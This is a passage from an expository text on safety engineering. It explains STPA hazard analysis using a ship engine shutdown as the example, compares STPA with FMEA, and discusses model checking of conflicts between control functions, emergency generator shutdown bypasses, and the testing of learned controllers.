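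*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with a security device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled them during the crossing. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived to remove them. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of the device would cover missed thefts and cars disabled at random, but not the ferry problem, because being on a ferry is not a failure of any part.

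Their other examples include a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012, 19 years after the Warsaw accident. After a soft touchdown in a crosswind, the weight-on-wheels switches did not register the landing, and the thrust reversers stayed closed. The pilots expected them to open as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The extra thrust pushed the aircraft forwards, and it hit a highway embankment.

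### STPA applied to an engine shutdown

STPA starts with the losses people want to prevent and works down to the commands that could cause them. It can be applied, for example, to a function that stops a ship's main engine when cooling-water pressure is low, like the one on the Dali.

**Step 1: losses and hazards.** Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Two hazards matter here:

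- H-1: the ship cannot control its course, which could kill people or destroy the ship or something it hits.
- H-2: the engine runs in a condition that will wreck it.

The definition requires the analyst to consider the worst place for a ship to lose propulsion, such as near a bridge, even though the loss may be harmless in mid-ocean. The list also depends on whom the analyst asks. An engine maker working alone might list only H-2, so no conflict would appear. Leveson and Thomas advise asking all the system's stakeholders what they value, and these could include the owners of bridges on the ship's route.

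In the second step, the analyst draws a diagram of the control structure, showing the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive. The engine's safety system receives cooling pressure readings and can send a stop command, which the crew may be able to cancel. The diagram shows that the safety system does not receive the ship's position, so it would act the same way in a harbour as in open sea. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a flaw, such as two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same component.

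In step 3, the analyst identifies unsafe control actions by looking for situations in which each command would lead to a hazard. Stopping the engine is a momentary command, so the last two rows below cover the time when the safety system keeps the engine stopped.

| Stop command | Situation in which this is unsafe | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Cooling has failed | H-2 |
| Provided | The ship needs propulsion to steer past an obstacle | H-1 |
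| Too early | A standby pump is about to restore the pressure | H-1 |
| Too late | The engine has already overheated | H-2 |
| Stopped too soon | The engine can restart before cooling returns | H-2 |
| Applied too long | The engine stays blocked after cooling returns | H-1 |

The first two rows conflict when their situations occur together. If cooling fails while the ship is steering past an obstacle, stopping the engine leads to H-1 and leaving it running leads to H-2. An analyst who treats the rows as separate problems could miss this, so it is useful to also check whether the situations in each pair of "provided" and "not provided" rows could occur at once.

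In step 4, the analyst identifies loss scenarios, which describe how each unsafe command could come about. Thomas lists causes such as a controller's false belief about the process, missing or delayed feedback, and conflicting commands from another controller. If the unsafe command is to stop the engine near an obstacle, one scenario is a blackout that stops the cooling and steering pumps together. The analyst could recommend slowing the engine instead of stopping it, or letting the captain block the shutdown before entering a harbour.

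Filling in the table takes knowledge that the method does not supply. The analyst must know that a ship steers poorly when its propeller stops, that the cooling pumps depend on a particular electrical supply, and how long the pumps take to restart. An engine specialist may know none of this, while a harbour pilot would probably see the danger of stopping the propeller near a bridge immediately.

### How STPA compares with older methods

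Leveson and Thomas claim that in every evaluation STPA found all the causes that traditional methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Leveson developed the method, and as evidence they cite presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops. Other comparisons have had more mixed results.

Sulaman and colleagues compared the two methods on a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, of broadly similar types. The paper's text reports that both methods found 13 of the hazards, only STPA found 9, and only FMEA found 8. But its table shows 11 found only by STPA. The figures differ because two STPA hazards each match two FMEA hazards, so 11 STPA hazards correspond to 13 FMEA hazards. Counting the shared hazards as 11 gives 30 in all, of which STPA missed 8 and FMEA missed 11.

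Three of the hazards found only with STPA were forms of unwanted automatic braking, which Uber's one-second wait was meant to prevent. Two involved interactions between components, while none of the hazards found only with FMEA did. That fits the theory behind STPA, but there are too few hazards to support a firm conclusion. STPA also gave more detailed causes, including delayed signals.

Sulaman had carried out the STPA for an earlier study, and Beer, an experienced consultant, did the FMEA without seeing its results. The analyses were therefore independent, but any difference between them could come from the analysts instead of the methods. Neither analyst found a hazard involving human error. The paper suggests that the system has little human input, which is odd because the system's first response is to warn the driver. The paper has no category for conflicts between objectives, so it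 cannot show which method finds more of them.

*Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes seminars and workshops for about 60 staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Using STPA, participants found real flaws in control-system designs that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. Thomas, who led the project, is also an author of the handbook. No comparison group reviewed the same designs again with an older method, so some of the new findings may have come from different people taking a fresh look.

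*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* compares STPA with functional hazard analysis, which examines what happens when a system's functions go wrong, and concludes that STPA is the better choice for systems made of several interacting, software-heavy parts. An EPRI-sponsored comparison of six approaches, summarised by the NRC, found that no single method was sufficient and that analysts had to combine several. *Review of the safety engineering techniques for a complex ship system* rates newer methods, including STPA, as more suitable than traditional ones but also more complex and resource-intensive. The greater need for resources contradicts the handbook's claim about cost.

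There is a stronger case for using both methods than for replacing FMEA, because a worn pump and a badly chosen shutdown can each disable a ship, and an analyst looking for one may miss the other.

### Completeness, skill and long lists

STPA cannot prove that an analysis is complete. Its categories cover the ways a command can be wrong, but the analyst still has to think of the situations in which it would be wrong, such as when a car is on a ferry. The number of possible situations is unlimited, so the analyst may leave some out.

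Supporters of a fixed format reply that it at least makes gaps easier to see. 向山 (2025), in advice published by the Japanese association JASA, argues that working through a template gives some objectivity and coverage, whereas an analyst who only studies the diagram may leave large gaps. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a similarly formal structure for the last step of STPA, partly so that reviewers can check scenarios for completeness. Either format should help a reviewer notice an empty row, but not a situation that nobody has imagined.

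The results also depend on the analyst. NRC staff who took part in the trial wrote that the agency lacked specific enough criteria for judging an analysis or the analysts' competence. However, the trial found that a small team with varied backgrounds could reach consistent results. Thomas and colleagues recommend practice on real projects with an expert facilitator. They mention an 80-hour training course, a substantial commitment for a small manufacturer.

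STPA can also produce many findings. The single command in the example needed six rows, so a ship with 40 such commands would need about 240, each with several possible scenarios. Sulaman and colleagues point out that STPA has no step for ranking findings, whereas FMEA ranks failures by a risk priority number.

Leveson and Thomas reply that analysts can rank each finding by the losses it could lead to. This is especially useful for a conflict because it shows what is at stake on each side. Here, H-1 could kill people, while H-2 mostly means an expensive repair. But the ranking does not include how likely each outcome is. In *STPA Guide*, Berger offers optional extensions to the method and lists the risk priority number among the keywords. In *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Koivisto (2025) studies how to use STPA alongside probability estimates, using a backup cooling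 system at Finland's Loviisa nuclear plant as the case.

A risk priority number can also mislead. In the scale that Sulaman and colleagues print, a fault scores 5 for detectability if existing controls are very likely to detect its cause. A risk priority number multiplied by that score would rank a hidden fault below an obvious one that is equally severe and likely. FMEA normally gives higher scores to faults that are harder to detect.

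### Checking for conflicts by computer

Software can examine far more combinations of functions than a review team can. Engineers describe each function as a set of states, with the conditions for moving between them and the command each state sends. A program called a model checker then explores every combination of states the functions can reach and reports any that breaks a stated rule, usually with the sequence of events that led to it.

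Suppose a car has three functions:

- cruise control, which can be off, holding speed or accelerating
- emergency braking, which can be idle or braking
- a post-collision function, which can be idle, pulling over or holding the car still

Three vehicle control functions with three, two and three states have 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations of states, and a program can check each one against a rule. If the rule is that one function may not request acceleration while another requests braking, the program will report the case in which cruise control accelerates while emergency braking is active. Eighteen functions with three states each would have about 387 million combinations, which a program can still search.

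The checker finds the conflict, but engineers must decide how to resolve it. They could rank the functions, as many telephone exchanges do with their features. For brakes, they could instead have the car apply the strongest braking that any function commands. This avoids braking too little, but the car will respond to every function's false alarms. If two functions each brake unnecessarily once in 10,000 miles, the car will do so about twice in that distance. Without such a rule, engineers may have to switch one function off, as they did with the Volvo's own braking in Tempe.

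A program can also check the priority rules themselves. If engineers write the rules for one pair of functions at a time, they might give function A priority over B, B over C, and C over A. Each rule makes sense separately, but when all three functions send commands at once, the rules don't determine which command to follow.

Checking only for functions that command the same actuator will miss many conflicts. When the Cruise taxi dragged the pedestrian in San Francisco, no other function was commanding the car to stay still. A checker could have found the problem only if engineers had written a rule against moving with a person underneath and had included that possibility in their model of the street. The heater and fan in the earlier example of a house also have separate actuators, but they interact through the air.

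A program can find some conflicts just by comparing numbers from different documents, such as the Dali's shutdown delay and restart times, or the voltage limits for Spain's grid and its power plants. The comparison is trivial once someone has identified which numbers to compare. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can help identify them, because its "too early" and "too late" rows require analysts to consider what else has to happen before or after a command.

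### Letting a machine run to destruction

Some industries have decided in advance that a machine should keep running in an emergency even if this may wreck it. A nuclear power station needs electricity to cool its fuel after the reactor shuts down. If the grid fails, diesel generators must supply that electricity, for up to 30 days according to the NRC's *Application and Testing of Onsite Emergency Alternating Current Power Sources* (2021).

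These generators have many protective shutdowns for use during routine tests, but an emergency signal usually bypasses most of them. An NRC review plan asks reviewers to make sure that "normal protective interlocks do not preclude engine operation during emergency conditions". In the typical design that the NRC describes, four shutdowns always stay active:

- engine overspeed
- generator differential protection, which compares the current at the two ends of the windings to detect an internal fault
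- generator overcurrent
- low lubricating-oil pressure

With most of these faults, the generator would probably soon stop anyway, so shutting it down loses little electricity and may save a machine the crew can restart. The same reasoning supported the oil-pressure shutdowns on Viking Sky. The list does not include low cooling-water pressure, which stopped the Dali's engine.

Practice varies even within one site. According to an NRC table, Unit 1 at Arkansas Nuclear One bypasses none of its generator shutdowns. Unit 2 keeps a few active, including those for overspeed and low oil pressure, and bypasses the rest when a safety injection signal starts emergency cooling of the reactor. As with the factory pump, the priority rule works only if its trigger occurs. If the grid failed without that signal, all of Unit 2's generator shutdowns would apparently remain active.

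The main argument for bypassing a shutdown is that a false reading may have triggered it. In comments on draft guidance, recorded by the NRC, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, wanted to bypass every generator shutdown except overspeed and differential protection. It read the draft as suggesting that a shutdown should stay active if operators could not react in time. The institute argued the opposite, because operators are not normally beside the generator when an accident begins, so nobody may be there to restart it after a false alarm.

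Both arguments have some force, and the answer depends on how often each kind of event happens and how much harm it does. Suppose that in 1,000 emergencies a particular shutdown would stop a healthy generator ten times and a faulty one twice. Bypassing it would keep the power on in ten cases and might wreck an engine in two. This is worthwhile unless a wrecked engine is more than five times as bad as a false stop. A wrecked engine might be that much worse if an operator could restart the healthy generator within minutes but the station needed power for a month. If nobody could reach the generator for an hour, the false stop would be much more serious.

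A bypass can itself go wrong. NRC's *Emergency Diesel Generator Electrical Trip Lock-Out Features* (1977) describes a test at the Beaver Valley 1 station in Pennsylvania. In emergency mode, only two faults were supposed to open the generator's output breaker, but it also opened when staff tested a third, the field-voltage interlock. The generator could therefore have been cut off from the equipment it was meant to supply, although the written priority rule was correct.

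Under NFPA 20, the US standard for fire pumps, a diesel engine that has started because of a fire must keep running despite low oil pressure or overheating, though overspeed still stops it. During a routine test with no fire, low oil pressure does stop it. It makes sense to protect the engine less during a fire than a nuclear plant's generator, because a pump that destroys itself after 20 minutes may already have controlled the fire, while a generator that does so may leave a reactor without power for weeks. Because the controls respond the same way to a faulty sensor and a real loss of oil, the owner will occasionally lose an engine that a shutdown would have saved.

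### Controllers without written priorities

A learned controller's choices depend on a large set of numbers adjusted during training, so there is no written priority rule for an engineer to read. STPA's first three steps still apply because they concern commands and situations, not how the controller chooses a command.

The compressor problem in SafeOR-Gym, published in 2025, shows how an STPA table could become a set of tests. The violation score used by Ramanujam and colleagues covers most of the same categories:

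- missing a service: maintenance not provided
- servicing too soon: maintenance too early
- interrupting a service: maintenance stopped too soon
- prolonging a service: maintenance applied too long

If maintenance is unsafe to perform at all, for instance because the other compressors cannot meet demand, the problem appears only indirectly, as a shortage of gas.

An engineer can discover a learned controller's priorities by testing it in situations where every choice fails to meet at least one objective. Suppose one of three compressors reaches its service limit on a day when the other two can supply only 90 per cent of demand and outside gas is expensive. The engineer records whether the controller services the compressor, then repeats the test with a smaller shortage or cheaper gas until the choice changes. This shows roughly how the controller ranks its objectives in the situations tested,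 but it may behave differently in others.

These tests have to use the finished controller, because the very different results on the compressor problem showed that the reward alone does not determine what a controller learns. The fourth step of STPA also needs different questions for a learned controller. An analyst can look through a hand-written controller for the rule that allowed an unsafe command, but a learned controller may issue one because of an objective missing from the reward, a situation missing from the training or a mistake in the simulator.

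Retraining can make earlier test results out of date. Luo and colleagues tested a cooling controller that retrained every day, so a priority that engineers measured on Monday might have changed by Tuesday. Automatic tests after each retraining would catch some of these changes.

The fixed limits around such a controller are easier to check, because people write them down. In the cooling trials, some of these limits contradicted one another. A program could look for such contradictions in advance by taking many combinations of weather and cooling demand and searching, for each one, for a command that satisfies every limit. Limits on commands are straightforward to check this way, but limits on water temperature also require a model that predicts how the plant will respond. If that model is wrong, the controller may still find no permitted action, so it also needs a fallback.
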